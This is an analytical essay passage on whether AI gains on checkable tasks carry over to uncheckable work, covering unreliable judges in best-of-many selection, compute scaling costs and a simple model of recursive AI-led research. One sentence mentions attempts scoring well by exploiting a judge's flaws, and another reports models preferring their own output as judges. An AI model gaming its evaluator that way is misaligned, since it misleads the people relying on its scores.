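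Science often has no quick way to check whether an idea is correct. Copernicus put the planets on circular orbits around the Sun, and his model made less accurate predictions than the older one with the Earth at the centre. A system that rewarded predictive accuracy alone would have rejected it. The podcaster Patel concludes in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* that verifying a correct idea can take decades or longer, and that ideas survive in the meantime through judgement that nobody can yet turn into a training signal.

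A hypothetical example shows how much an unreliable judge can reduce the benefit of generating many attempts. Suppose the quality of 1,000 attempts follows a bell curve. An exact verifier picks the best attempt, which lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. A judge whose scores follow a similar curve but have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality will pick an attempt about 0.97 standard deviations above the average (3.24 × 0.3). An exact verifier would do as well with four attempts. This assumes that the judge's errors are random. If some attempts score well by exploiting flaws in the judge, generating more attempts can make the final choice worse.

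Segler and colleagues' chemistry planner shows that a program can learn useful heuristics from human records where no quick check exists, but it is much less clear that such a program can keep improving itself. Epoch AI's test on its own work is discouraging because the models were poor judges and preferred their own output to better human work.

The most informative test would compare several versions of one model, each given a different amount of reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked exactly. Graders who don't know which version they are judging could then score each one on work that can't be checked exactly. If scores rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, that would support Patel's claim that progress in AI research will spread to other fields. Success at unfamiliar video games would not help decide between Patel and Erdil, because Erdil expects AI to be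 able to beat any game on the Steam store within a year.

### The cost of more computation

Extra computation has nearly always helped the systems described so far, but each tenfold increase usually adds a similar gain. When Hubert and colleagues increased AlphaProof's computation from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved another 4.4% of past olympiad problems. If that rate continued, the next 4.4% would take 5,000 TPU-days per problem. That much computation may be reasonable for a famous theorem, which has to be proved only once, but unreasonable for a task that a company performs every day.

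Sutton assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper, but falling prices explain only part of its recent growth. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, doubling about every five months. If the computation a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, the same spending would have bought only about four times as much by the end of that period. Much of the growth therefore came from greater spending and from chip factories that could switch to AI, and Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out.

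Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Patel (no relation) that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Brooks's question about total cost has become more pressing since he asked it.

Better software could keep progress going after spending slows, and this is where Patel and Erdil differ most. In a simple model, the first round of AI-led research doubles efficiency, and each later round brings r times as many doublings as the round before:

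| r | Total number of doublings | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit within the model | Until something else stops it |

A modest change in r makes the difference between a brief improvement and an explosion, which may be why informed people give such different probabilities of an explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is not enough to determine r, because it covers a single year in which the supply of computation was also growing quickly.

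To measure r, a laboratory could hold its computation and external data fixed while AI did more and more of the research, and record how much each round improved efficiency. Growing gains would support Patel and Kokotajlo, and shrinking gains would support Erdil. Without such an experiment, the best evidence may come when growth in spending slows. If models still improved at the same pace, the gains would have to come from software. If progress slowed too, Brooks's objection about cost would have been the more important one.
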